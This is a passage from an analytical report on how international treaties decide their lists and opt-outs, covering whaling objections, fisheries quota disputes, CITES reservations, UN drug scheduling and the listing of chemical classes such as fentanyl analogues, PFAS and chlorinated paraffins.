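| Japan | Outside the convention | 2019–22 | 1,136 |
| Iceland | Reservation | 2006–22 | 1,454 |

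While Japan was bound by the moratorium, it killed more whales under research permits than Norway did under its objection. A treaty without a right to object would therefore not have stopped the largest hunt of the period.

Norway paused its commercial hunt after 1987 and resumed it in 1993. It has since taken about 510 minke whales a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, puts the average before the moratorium at 2,000. Norway sets its own quota, so the moratorium does not directly explain the fall. The group describes the industry as in crisis, and weak demand probably explains much of the fall.

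Iceland had missed its chance to object, but it left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Eighteen governments protested, but the commission let Iceland in by 19 votes to 18. Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, and resumed it that year. This is a worrying precedent for any treaty that permits reservations on joining, because a government that misses a 90-day deadline to object could leave and rejoin with a reservation.

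Japan took the more drastic step of leaving the whaling convention. In 2018 it proposed reopening commercial whaling on abundant stocks, lost by 41 votes to 27, and left on 30 June 2019. As a non-member it could no longer issue itself research permits, so it ended its Antarctic hunt, arguably leaving the whales there better off, and whaled commercially in its own waters. Its yearly catch fell from about 640 whales to about 300.

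Iceland may be the next country to stop commercial whaling. Its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban it permanently, according to *Iceland plans permanent Whaling ban, leaving only Norway and Japan* (The News International, 2026). It had allowed whalers to take 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales in 2026. By September they had killed 80 fin whales, according to campaigners' figures cited in *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026).

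The moratorium looks secure, because lifting it would also take three quarters of the votes. If all 89 members voted, 23 votes against would keep it in place. At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that opened a path back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reported that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day. The three-quarters rule also makes it hard to add to the ban. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed at the same meeting, as it had several times before.

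### The halibut dispute of 1995

Fisheries bodies have a harder problem than the whaling commission because they divide a fixed catch among competing fleets. In the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), a member had 60 days to object to a quota. If one objected, the others got extra time to do the same, and if a majority objected, the quota did not bind any member.

For 1995, NAFO limited the total catch of Greenland halibut (turbot) to 27,000 tonnes, giving Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400. The EU had wanted far more, since Spanish and Portuguese trawlers had recently taken most of the catch. It narrowly lost the vote, objected, and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes. If the EU had caught that amount and everyone else had caught their full share, the total would have reached about 42,000 tonnes, more than 50% above the limit.

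The objection was lawful, but Canada's response probably wasn't. Canada changed its regulations so that its officers could arrest Spanish and Portuguese vessels on the high seas, and on 9 March 1995 a patrol ship fired warning shots at the Spanish trawler *Estai*, seized it and took it to Newfoundland. Canada accused the crew of using an illegal net and catching undersized fish. Spain sued at the International Court of Justice, but Canada had excluded such disputes from the court's jurisdiction in 1994, so in 1998 the court declined to hear the case.

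The two sides had settled by then. In April 1995 Canada dropped the charges and agreed to a larger EU share, and the EU accepted an observer on every vessel. From 1996 the EU had more than half of the quota for the waters outside Canada's zone. So the EU gained from its objection, although only after a confrontation at sea. Canada could point to better enforcement, which had been part of its complaint all along.

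NAFO's rules gave Canada no way to challenge the objection on its merits. The EU did not have to show that its quota was unfair or that its alternative would protect the fish. Amendments in force since 2017 now require an objector to explain its objection and state what it will do instead, and they allow other members to ask for a panel to review the case.

### Objections that a panel reviews

The convention of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation has provided for such a review since it took effect in 2012. A member has 60 days to object, and may do so only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or that the decision conflicts with the convention or the international law of the sea. It must also adopt alternative measures equivalent in effect to the decision it rejects. A panel of three then examines the objection and the alternative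 measures. If the panel finds no valid ground, the member must comply or start formal dispute proceedings.

Russia brought the first case in 2013. The commission had divided that year's catch of jack mackerel largely according to what each fleet had caught in 2010, but it gave Russia nothing because other members did not believe Russia's reported catch. Russia objected and set itself a quota of nearly 20,000 tonnes. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which served as registry, reported in its notice *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings* (2013) that the panel ruled on 5 July, four days after its hearing.

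The panel agreed with Russia that excluding it completely was unjustified discrimination. But the quota Russia had chosen would have come on top of the agreed total, so it was not equivalent in effect. The panel recommended that Russia fish only once it was clear that the other fleets would leave part of the total uncaught. Under NAFO's old rules, an objection would have let Russia keep the whole 20,000 tonnes.

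In March 2018, Ecuador objected to its share of about a quarter of one percent of the jack mackerel catch. It argued that the commission had discriminated against it in both procedure and result. Another issue was whether a panel could change the total catch, according to the abstract of *The Objection by the Republic of Ecuador to a Decision* (2023). Ecuador lost because the panel found neither discrimination nor a breach of the convention. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel Findings and Recommendations* (2018) is dated 5 June, 69 days after the objection.

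Russia objected again in 2023. The commission had adopted that year's jack mackerel measure in February, and the panel issued its findings on 1 July, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. This speed matters because a ruling issued after the fishing season is of little use.

### Reservations under CITES

A CITES reservation usually helps a country less than an objection to a catch limit does. CITES's *Reservations entered by Parties in effect from 24 March 2025* (2025) names 31 of about 185 parties as having reservations on species in Appendix I or II. Japan has one of the longest lists, with ten whales and dolphins and 13 shark entries. Norway and Iceland also have reservations on several whales, and Saudi Arabia has them on falcons and eagles.

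The other parties treat a reserving party as a non-member for trade in that species, so the value of a reservation depends on the market among countries that have also opted out. For example, a German company cannot import Icelandic fin whale meat for sale, despite Iceland's reservation, because fin whales are on Appendix I. A Japanese company can, because Japan has its own reservation on fin whales. Under US rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a shipment between two reserving parties needs no CITES document unless it passes through a party that is bound by the listing.

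A reservation makes even less difference for Appendix II species, because commercial trade in them is legal and importing countries will ask for comparable papers. When Japan entered reservations on five shark species in 2013, it promised to follow the export permit procedures voluntarily, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Réserves de la République du Yémen, de la République coopérative du Guyana* (2013). The reservations probably mattered more for sharks that Japanese boats catch on the high seas and land at home, since CITES counts those landings as trade too.

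Some reservations look more like protests. In 2019, eight African countries entered reservations on giraffes and on two species of mako shark, although four of them (Botswana, Eswatini, Zambia and Zimbabwe) have no coast.

Other parties reserve only to gain time, so a count of reservations overstates how many governments reject a listing. Canada reserved on the listings adopted in Panama because it had not finished its domestic legal procedures, and withdrew the reservation in March 2025, two years after the listings took effect, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Retrait de réserves par le Canada* (2025). Indonesia has reserved for 24 months on the zero export quotas for guitarfishes and wedgefishes that the parties adopted in Samarkand. Its reservation lapses on 5 December 2027, according to the Department's *Réserves à l’égard des amendements à l’Annexe II par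 l’Indonésie* (2026).

### Do opt-outs make stricter lists possible?

Supporters of opt-outs argue that a majority can adopt a demanding rule because the minority does not have to follow it. Without opt-outs, they say, the minority would insist on a veto, as under the Rotterdam Convention, or leave. The whaling countries fit this argument fairly well. Norway kept its objection to the moratorium and has stayed in the whaling convention. Iceland and Japan had no objection in place when they left, and Iceland rejoined once it could have a reservation. Three countries are weak evidence, especially since Iceland and Japan had other grievances. Still, the commission seems very unlikely to have adopted a zero catch limit in 1982 if Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union had each held a veto.

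Critics reply that opt-outs exempt the states whose conduct the rule is meant to change. The catch table also supports their argument. Whalers killed about 27,700 whales under objections, and the three countries responsible were among the few with large fleets.

Several governments that were free to continue whaling did not, although the critics' argument assumes they would. Peru and Japan withdrew their objections, and the Soviet Union stopped whaling with its objection still in force. Japan was under pressure from the United States, which controlled fishing grounds that Japan wanted. The moratorium gave the United States a clear standard to enforce, even against a country that the moratorium did not legally bind. The pressure worked only while the United States had something to withhold, and it did not stop Japan from switching to research permits.

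The damage an opt-out does seems to depend on whether the objector needs anyone else's cooperation. Under CITES, a trader needs a buyer in a country that has also opted out. A trawler can fish without another country's cooperation, and every extra tonne it catches comes from a stock that others are trying to preserve. The case for review is therefore much stronger in fisheries than in trade.

The South Pacific rules are the best answer so far, because they let a member reject an unfair share without rejecting the limit on the total. But the objections from Russia in 2013 and Ecuador in 2018 were easy tests. Both countries wanted more mackerel, and neither had a dominant fleet in the fishery. Chile holds well over half of the quota, and no panel has yet considered an objection from a member that could exceed the limit on its own.

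## How does the United Nations decide which drugs to control?

The 53 elected members of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND) decide which drugs parties to the UN drug conventions must control, so most parties have no vote. The Commission holds its main session in Vienna each March and acts on advice from the World Health Organization (WHO). It has recently accepted WHO's advice on new synthetic drugs with no votes against. But it rejected most of WHO's advice on cannabis in 2020, and in 2026 WHO's advice on the coca leaf left it with nothing to vote on.

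### Two conventions, eight schedules

The 1961 convention mainly covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, while the 1971 convention mainly covers hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives. Each has four schedules, and a listing generally limits a drug to medical and scientific use. Schedule IV is the strictest list in the 1961 convention but the mildest in the 1971 one.

| Schedule | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
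|---|---|---|
| I | Standard controls (cocaine, coca leaf, cannabis) | Strictest controls, with almost no medical use (LSD) |
| II | Standard controls with lighter rules for retail sale (codeine) | Strict controls (many synthetic cannabinoids) |
| III | Preparations with little risk of abuse, under lighter controls | Lighter controls (some barbiturates) |
| IV | Schedule I drugs that parties may need to control even more tightly (heroin) | Lightest controls (diazepam) |

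Schedule IV of the 1961 convention adds a duty to ban a drug for everything except research, but a party must do so only if it thinks a ban is the best way to protect public health (United Nations, 1961).

### From notification to vote

A party can ask for a change even if it has no seat on the Commission. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD) then reviews the substance. WHO chooses the committee's members, whereas governments nominate the members of the Stockholm Convention's review committee by region. For the coca leaf, WHO began collecting data a year before the committee met, according to CND Blog's *48th WHO ECDD Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2025). WHO openly invited applications to write review reports and published the reports for governments to comment on.

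The committee applies a different test under each treaty. Under the 1961 convention, a substance qualifies if it is "liable to similar abuse and productive of similar ill effects" as drugs already in Schedule I or II, or if it can be converted into such a drug. Medical value is part of the test only for Schedule IV, which is for especially dangerous drugs without substantial therapeutic advantages to offset the danger.

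The United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) sets a two-part test for controlling a substance. First, the substance must either cause abuse and harm similar to those of a listed substance, or be able to cause dependence and act on the central nervous system strongly enough to produce hallucinations or disturb movement, thinking, behaviour, perception or mood. Second, there must be sufficient evidence that people abuse it, or are likely to, on a scale that creates "a public health and social problem" warranting international control. WHO must also tell the Commission how useful the substance is in medicine.

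WHO can meet this test without much direct evidence from people. According to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026), WHO told the Commission in March 2026 that nobody had studied how likely people were to abuse MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid. WHO relied instead on animal tests, reports of poisonings and deaths, and the drug's similarity to cannabinoids already in Schedule II.

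The Commission then votes. If 49 members attend and 10 abstain, 20 votes are enough to list a drug under the 1961 convention, but listing one under the 1971 convention still requires 36.

Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can only accept or reject WHO's advice, so it cannot pick another schedule or list a drug that WHO has not recommended. Under the 1971 convention, it can go against WHO except on medical questions, but it is unclear which questions count as medical. Doctors can say how often people overdose on a drug, but whether that problem warrants a treaty listing is partly a political judgement.

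A party that disagrees with a Commission decision can ask the UN Economic and Social Council, which elects the Commission's members, to review it. The party has 90 days to ask under the 1961 convention and 180 under the 1971 one. The Council can confirm, alter or reverse the decision, which stays in effect during the review. Under the 1961 convention, parties can request a review only of decisions that amend a schedule, not of refusals to amend one.

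### What difference an elected commission makes

The 1971 convention has 184 parties, according to the treaty record in *Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, so the 36 votes needed for a listing are less than a fifth of that number. The 1961 convention is the harshest of the treaties compared so far for a party without a seat on the Commission, because such a party can neither vote nor opt out. That party's main protection is that the Commission cannot list anything without WHO's recommendation.

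The arrangement has practical advantages. The Commission can change the schedules every year, while CITES parties wait two or three years between conferences. Also, 49 of the Commission's 53 members took part in the 2026 votes. But the result can depend on which countries hold seats.

The European Union coordinates its members' votes on changes to the schedules. Only 13 EU states could vote in March 2025, but any change passes directly into EU rules, according to a Council of the EU document. The Council therefore authorises the states that can vote to present a common position.

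### Cannabis in 2020, and the votes since

In January 2019, WHO made eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances. The Commission accepted one of them in December 2020, as the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported in *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020).

The table lists that day's decisions, as recorded by the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, and some later ones. The 2026 figures are from the UN transcript, and the 2025 result is from Filter's *UN Drug Commission Votes to Ban Cannabis Compound Under International Treaty*. THC is the main intoxicant in cannabis, while cannabidiol is a non-intoxicating compound in the plant.

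| Date | WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Take cannabis and its resin out of Schedule IV (1961) | 27 | 25 | 1 | Accepted |
| December 2020 | Add dronabinol, a form of THC, to Schedule I (1961) | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| December 2020 | Take cannabis extracts and tinctures out of Schedule I (1961) | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| December 2020 | Exempt cannabidiol products with at most 0.2% THC (1961) | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
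| December 2020 | Add certain THC medicines to Schedule III (1961) | – | – | – | Rejected by consensus |
| March 2025 | Add hexahydrocannabinol (HHC) to Schedule II (1971) | All others present | 0 | 1 | Accepted |
| March 2026 | Add N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene to Schedule I (1961) | 48 | 0 | 1 | Accepted |
| March 2026 | Add N-desethyl etonitazene to Schedule I (1961) | 49 | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| March 2026 | Add MDMB-FUBINACA to Schedule II (1971) | 49 | 0 | 0 | Accepted |

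If one of the 27 governments that voted yes had voted no, the first vote would have tied and cannabis would have stayed in Schedule IV. Russia had organised a bloc, including 15 voting members, to oppose any change, according to the Transnational Institute's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy*.

Cannabis had shared Schedule IV with heroin for 59 years, which generally discouraged its medical use, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. The vote ended the extra duty to consider a near-total ban. Cannabis is still in Schedule I, with all of that schedule's controls, and the convention still forbids recreational use. The legal change was small, since each party had always judged for itself whether to impose the ban. The vote mainly removed an official finding that cannabis had no medical value to offset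 its dangers.

In the other 2020 votes, governments did not split consistently into strict and lenient groups. The cannabis plant is controlled under the 1961 convention and THC under the 1971 one, and WHO wanted both under the 1961 convention. Canada, Mexico, Uruguay and the United States had just voted to take cannabis out of Schedule IV, but they joined China and Russia in opposing the transfer of dronabinol, a form of THC. Every EU state on the Commission opposed the cannabidiol exemption.

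Hungary broke with the other EU members by voting against the first and third recommendations in the table. In December 2026, under a new government, it disavowed its votes against two of the recommendations and acknowledged that it had breached the EU's agreed position, according to *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes* (2026). Even with Hungary's support, the proposal on extracts would have lost by 26 to 25.

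The Commission has had much less trouble with new synthetic drugs. In March 2025 it listed six substances: four nitazenes (potent synthetic opioids), HHC and the muscle relaxant carisoprodol. The United States said it was "unable to vote" on HHC and carisoprodol. *Vienna after consensus* (2025), a report by the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network of groups that campaign for drug policy reform, notes that President Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO two months earlier. In 2026 the United States voted for all three of WHO's proposed listings, and the votes were unanimous except for Qatar's abstention on one of them.

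These drugs were probably easy to agree on because most have no known medical use and no lawful producers for a government to defend. The Commission's general policy resolutions are now more contentious, and all of them went to a vote in both years.

Even an uncontested listing takes weeks or months to become binding. The UN notified governments of the 2026 decisions on 29 May, about eleven weeks after the votes. The two opioid listings took effect that day and the MDMB-FUBINACA listing on 25 November, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026).

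### The coca leaf review

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves and made tea from them for thousands of years. The leaves typically contain 0.2% to 0.8% cocaine and are a mild stimulant, comparable to coffee. The 1961 convention puts the leaf in Schedule I alongside pure cocaine. In June 2023 Bolivia asked WHO to review that listing, and Colombia backed the request a year later.

*The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) gives a critical account of what followed. The outside academics WHO commissioned found no evidence of "clinically meaningful public health harms" from coca leaf and no significant potential for dependence. The Expert Committee nevertheless concluded in October 2025 that the leaf should stay in Schedule I. None of its 14 members came from the Andean region or had special expertise on coca.

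According to WHO (2026), the committee based this on how easily and profitably people can turn coca leaf into cocaine, at a time when the cocaine market and coca growing were both expanding. It accepted that traditional chewing and tea do not appear to pose significant risks to public health, but even a harmless substance can qualify under the convertibility part of the 1961 test.

Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca Chronicles*, call WHO's interpretation of convertibility controversial, and the convention gives their view some support. Drug companies extract morphine from poppy straw, the mown stalks and heads of the opium poppy, but the convention controls poppy straw through a separate article rather than Schedule I. A raw material therefore does not have to be on the schedules for governments to control it.

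The critics also have a good point about cultivation. Separate articles restrict the growing of coca bushes and would still apply if the leaf were removed from the schedules. WHO's committee warned that loosening controls on the leaf could pose a serious risk to public health, which is more convincing for trade. The permit rules for imports and exports cover coca leaves because they are a listed drug, and without those rules traffickers might find it easier to ship leaves to cocaine laboratories abroad. Jelsma also argues that the cocaine market has grown despite the listing, but this argument is weaker because the market might have grown faster without it.

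The Commission did not vote on coca in March 2026. WHO later wrote that the Commission had "confirmed" its conclusion, but the chair had only announced that no scheduling action was planned. Since the Commission can amend the 1961 schedules only on WHO's recommendation, a WHO committee of 14 people had in effect settled the matter. Without a Commission decision, Bolivia had nothing to appeal to the Economic and Social Council, although any party can restart the process with a new notification.

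### Ketamine: control against access

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that some people also take as a party drug. Patients given ketamine usually keep breathing on their own, so it is particularly useful in clinics that lack anaesthetists or reliable oxygen. In 2014 China proposed it for Schedule I of the 1971 convention, which would have ruled out nearly all medical use, and later asked for Schedule IV instead. WHO's committee had reviewed ketamine before and again advised against listing it, largely because a listing could make surgery harder to provide in poor countries. In March 2015 the Commission postponed its decision, and ketamine is still not on any of the schedules.

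The case for control is that a Schedule IV listing leaves medical use lawful, under licences and prescriptions. WHO was concerned about the practical effects, since a small hospital can run short of a lawful medicine if suppliers find the paperwork too much trouble. The Commission could have gone against WHO because China had proposed the listing under the 1971 convention. The Commission's hesitation suggests that enough members took the concern about surgery seriously.

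But not all developing countries oppose control. In March 2026 Kenya asked for further discussion leading to consideration of ketamine, which it said more people were using and misusing. In the same speech, it called for protecting patients' access to essential medicines. Kenya and Nigeria also wanted action on tramadol, an opioid painkiller that is not in the schedules. Nigeria said traffickers were flooding West Africa with extremely strong versions of it. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026) reported that China and India were meanwhile trying to align themselves with African countries on access to medicines.

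The Expert Committee's agenda for October 2026 did not include ketamine, but it did include preliminary reviews of two other anaesthetics, etomidate and medetomidine (UNODC, *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review*, 2026). The same conflict may well return.

### Do the schedules follow history or harm?

Critics say the schedules reflect past politics more than evidence of harm. The 1961 convention consolidated treaties from the previous half-century, as Neil Boister's introduction to the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* explains. Jelsma traces the coca listing to biased data and racist arguments that WHO used in the 1950s. A WHO research project found in 1995 that traditional use of coca appeared to have no negative health effects, but WHO did not publish the study after the United States threatened to cut its funding. Alcohol and tobacco are on none of the eight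 schedules.

The similarity test compares a new drug with those already listed, so a mistaken early entry can become the standard for later ones.

Defenders can reply that recent listings rest on evidence. WHO reviewed the effects and reported harm of the nine substances added in 2025 and 2026 before recommending that they be listed. Defenders can also argue that a schedule has to cover raw materials as well as finished drugs, which is WHO's case for keeping coca listed. In 2020, Russia's bloc also argued that changing the controls on cannabis would cause confusion.

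The first reply is persuasive for new drugs, but the critics mostly complain about old ones. An old entry stays unless WHO recommends a change and a majority of the Commission agrees. WHO's coca review was its first in more than 30 years, so a weak entry can last for decades because nobody has examined it.

In March 2025 the Commission voted 30 to 3, with 18 abstentions, to set up a panel of 19 independent experts to recommend improvements to the drug control system. According to ECOSOC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs*, the Commission is due to discuss the recommendations in 2027, ahead of a wider review in 2029. Replacing the similarity test would require amending the 1961 convention, but re-examining old entries would not, because WHO can already propose changes to the schedules without a government's request.

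## Should a list name single items or whole classes?

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs added two nitazenes to its schedules in 2026, each by name. This is item listing, which names single substances or species. China instead controls the nitazenes as a group, including any that nobody has made yet. This is class listing, which defines a group by a shared feature, such as a chemical structure. An item list can miss a close substitute, but a class list can cover things that are harmless or useful.

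The choice also decides who has to do the work. Under item listing, regulators must make a case against each new substance before it is listed. Under class listing, anyone who wants to use a harmless member must get it taken out. Item listing therefore suits a group in which new members appear slowly or most are harmless, while class listing suits one in which manufacturers can easily produce new variants and few of them have a lawful use.

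### Fentanyl and what replaced it

Fentanyl is an opioid painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Changing the molecule slightly produces an analogue, which may be just as dangerous. Fentanyl has been under international control since the 1960s, and the Commission added about a dozen analogues between 2017 and 2020, a few each year. Schedule I of the 1961 convention also covers the salts of the drugs it names and some other close chemical relatives, but these relatives don't include most fentanyl analogues.

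China, then the main source of fentanyls mailed to Americans, had listed 25 analogues one by one. Under US pressure, it began controlling the whole class on 1 May 2019, defining the class by the ways a molecule may differ from fentanyl. The United States had issued a similar temporary order in 2018, and Congress made it permanent in 2025.

Direct shipments from China to the United States fell sharply after the class control took effect, and new analogues became rarer. But Chinese suppliers turned to selling ingredients to Mexican groups, which made fentanyl themselves, and American deaths from synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. The rise in deaths is a poor argument against class listing, because most of them were due to fentanyl, which every relevant list already named. The class control could only remove the advantage of selling a slightly altered molecule, and it seems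 to have done that.

The nitazenes are a better test. A Swiss drug company developed these opioids in the 1950s but never brought one to market. The 1961 convention listed two from the start, but the others were not listed internationally. Sellers began offering the unlisted ones in 2019, and within a few years nitazenes made up most of the new opioids that European laboratories detected. The timing suggests that the fentanyl controls pushed chemists towards them. But the first of these unlisted nitazenes appeared at about the time China's control took effect, so some suppliers may have started switching before then.

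China controlled the nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and laboratories have already reported opioids from another group, the orphines. New types of synthetic cannabinoids also appeared after China controlled the main families in 2021. Sellers can still find substitutes after a class listing, but they have to look for a new family of drugs instead of a new variant. That is probably slower and riskier, though nobody has measured by how much.

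American scientists fairly objected that some members of the fentanyl class may have no opioid effect, and that a few might block opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. Strict licensing discourages the research needed to identify them. The 2025 law is meant to address this by simplifying registration for researchers.

The UN drug conventions are poorly suited to class listing because their tests concern an individual substance and its effects on people. To list a class, WHO would have to conclude that molecules nobody has taken are dangerous. It already judges substances partly by their resemblance to others, as it did with the cannabinoid MDMB-FUBINACA, so the Commission's practice is closer to class listing than it looks. But WHO has to repeat the assessment for every new molecule.

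### From one fluorinated compound to a range

The parties to the Stockholm Convention have moved much further towards listing whole classes. Their main test case has been PFAS, a large group of chemicals built on chains of carbon and fluorine that repel water and grease and hardly break down. In 2009 they listed one of these, PFOS, with its salts and a chemical used to make it. Ten years later they listed PFOA together with "its salts and PFOA-related compounds" in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annexes A and B* (2019). They used the same wording for a third compound, PFHxS, in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2022).

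The related compounds are mainly precursors, which turn into PFOA after use. If the annex named only PFOA, a manufacturer could lawfully sell a compound that became PFOA in a river.

In May 2025 the parties listed the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids as a class. The definition, printed in the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad's *Verdrag van Stockholm inzake persistente organische verontreinigende stoffen* (2026), covers acids with the formula CₙF₂ₙ₊₁COOH, where n runs from 8 to 20. Counting the carbon in the acid group, these acids have 9 to 21 carbon atoms, so one entry covers 13 chain lengths. PFOA, which has eight carbons, is usually counted as a long-chain acid, according to IPEN's *Guide to New POPs* (2025), a campaign network's briefing, but the new entry excludes it because PFOA has its own entry.

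The entry also covers the salts of these acids and any precursor that "may transform" into one of them, if the precursor contains a fluorinated chain of the right length that is not attached directly to a fluorine, chlorine or bromine atom. Chain length is easy to state and check, but whether a compound may transform is harder to determine, and for many compounds nobody has run the experiment.

### Two ways to define a chlorinated paraffin

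The other class listed in 2025, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, caused more trouble. Manufacturers use these mixtures to make plastics flexible and as lubricants in metalworking. The parties had already listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which Weber (2026), an environmental consultant, defines as having 10 to 13 carbons and at least 48% chlorine. Medium-chain paraffins begin at 14 carbons and had become a common replacement for them.

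A substance or mixture falls under the 2025 entry if it contains straight-chain molecules that meet either of two tests:

- They have 14 to 17 carbons and a chlorination level of at least 45% by weight.
- They have 14 or 15 carbons and at least five chlorine atoms, or 16 or 17 carbons and at least six.

The second test, which counts chlorine atoms, matters because producers describe their goods by the average chlorine content of the mixture. A product that averages 40% can still contain plenty of molecules above 45%, and under the first test alone its maker could argue that it was outside the ban. For a single molecule the two tests give the same result, because the numbers of chlorine atoms are the smallest that bring it up to 45%. A 16-carbon molecule with five chlorine atoms is about 44.5% chlorine, and one with six is about 49%.

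The review committee debated this at length in September 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024). The British official who drafted the assessment thought chlorine content was easier to use in a factory, while counting individual molecules worked better for environmental monitoring. The Belgian member warned that products with less than 45% chlorine might still contain persistent pollutants. China's member objected to widening the scope beyond the proposal, and the American and European industry associations added that some of the molecules had not gone through every stage of review.

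The procedural complaint has some merit, because a committee that widens a class at the last stage can include things it never examined. Here, though, the molecules it added were already present in the products under review, and leaving them out would have let producers keep selling them under a different average. The Finnish member accepted that expanding the scope so late was a procedural problem but wanted a listing that worked.

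The parties also limited how much of a listed molecule a product may contain by accident to 3% by weight, to be reviewed with the aim of lowering it. China had questioned a limit of 0.1%, noting that the limit for short-chain paraffins was 1%. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members later recalled that the 3% figure was meant to make the amendment easier to ratify and reflected what factories could technically achieve. A producer can stay under it by checking how much of the raw paraffin has 14 to 17 carbons before adding chlorine, which is far simpler than analysing the finished mixture. The committee had wanted parties to require producers to disclose such figures, but the COP only encouraged it.

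Users further down the supply chain have a harder time. The aerospace industry told the committee in 2025 that it had identified 82 registry numbers for products to check, and that long-chain paraffins, which are not listed, could contain medium-chain ones. A monitoring expert reported that analysing the baseline samples for chlorinated paraffins had taken a year. The 2025 listings of both classes take effect for most parties on 16 December 2026, under the timetable in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), with exemptions for particular uses.

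### Why the committee keeps lists of members

Customs officers can do little with a formula in which n runs from 8 to 20, so the committee keeps indicative lists of the substances that each of the three newest PFAS entries covers. The COP asked for these lists because there were too many substances to name in the annex and because chemists could create new ones that met the definition. The lists include compounds that are only theoretically possible, partly so that companies can avoid designing them into products.

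The definition in the annex creates the legal duty, and the list only helps people apply it. China's member still asked whether the lists were part of the Convention, and complained that some compounds appeared on both the PFOA list and the long-chain list, which he thought could lead countries to commit breaches by mistake. The Swiss member answered that the lists were only guidance. That is correct in law, but if a company's product appears on an official list, its customers may not care about the distinction.

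Registry numbers add to the confusion because one number can cover products with different compositions. AGC Chemicals Europe, a fluorochemical producer, asked for a longer footnote to one such entry, "Perfluoro compounds, C5-18". The draft footnote already stated that the number could include compounds that meet the long-chain definition. The lists keep changing, and the UK government's *Call for comments on a revised indicative list for long-chain PFCAs* (2026) invited comments on the latest version.

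### How far a class should stretch

A class can include many compounds for which evidence is lacking, as with the brominated dioxins, on which the committee deferred its decision in 2025. Up to 4,200 of them and their mixed bromine-chlorine relatives could exist in theory, far more than anyone has tested. The Swiss member, who drafted the risk profile, thought that those with four to eight halogen atoms definitely met the persistence test, those with two or three probably did, and those with one probably did not. He filled gaps in the toxicity data by read-across, inferring a compound's effects from those of similar compounds. An American observer suggested listing only those with four or more halogens. This seems the sensible course, particularly since the committee's members had agreed in a smaller working group that this part of the class qualified.

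Listing a wide class can also take away the replacements for chemicals already banned. In 2024 IPEN asked the committee to warn against "regrettable substitution", in which industry replaces a banned chemical with one that turns out to be just as bad. Some members wanted the warning to mention short-chain PFAS. China's member replied that industry was successfully using some of these in place of listed chemicals, and that restricting the whole group would cause difficulties for Chinese manufacturers. Supporters pointed out that the text banned nothing. The members settled on a general warning and moved the disputed phrase to a footnote.

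Flame retardants illustrate IPEN's concern. Industry has used TBPH, a brominated compound, to replace others that the Convention bans, and the EU has now proposed listing TBPH too. Norway has proposed listing another brominated flame retardant, DBDPE, "and its related substances". Both proposals were on the agenda for September 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. If each replacement needs its own review of several years, industry can switch to a new one before the review of the last is finished.

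### Species that inspectors cannot tell apart

CITES parties have another reason to list classes. They may put a healthy species on Appendix II if inspectors would otherwise confuse it with a threatened one. In 2022 they listed roughly 50 requiem shark species. Fewer than half qualified on their own, and the rest were listed as look-alikes. The parties have also listed the entire orchid family, which accounts for well over half of all species in the appendices.

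The EU and Panama's failed 2025 proposal on freshwater eels relied on the same look-alike rule. The European eel has been on Appendix II since 2007, but telling it from its relatives takes a DNA test when the eels are young or processed, according to FishSec's *Proposal to list all Anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025). Smugglers can therefore label European eels as American ones. Another argument was that eel farms depend entirely on young eels caught in the wild, so as the well-known species run short, buyers are likely to turn to others that nobody monitors closely.

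The eel listing would have required Appendix II paperwork even for healthy species. That is a reasonable objection for a country that exports only abundant eels. It is much weaker for Japanese and American eels, which FishSec considers eligible for listing on their own merits. Japan, China, the United States and Canada all voted no. The rapid tests that opponents preferred might help, but only if inspectors choose the right crates to test.

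### Chemical weapons by the family

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, listing a wide class does not deprive farmers or hospitals of chemicals they need, because the nerve agents in Schedule 1 have almost no peaceful use. A single family entry there can cover thousands of possible compounds, most of which nobody has ever made. A family entry still needs a boundary, however, and someone can use an agent that lies outside it. The Novichok used on Navalny fell just outside the families added in 2019.

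The drafters took more care with Schedule 2, which covers chemicals with more commercial uses. One broad family entry names a pesticide, fonofos, as an exception, so that an otherwise useful class doesn't have to be narrowed for the sake of one product.

The table sets out what a class definition needs in order to work.

| Requirement | Where a listing meets it | Where it gets difficult |
|---|---|---|
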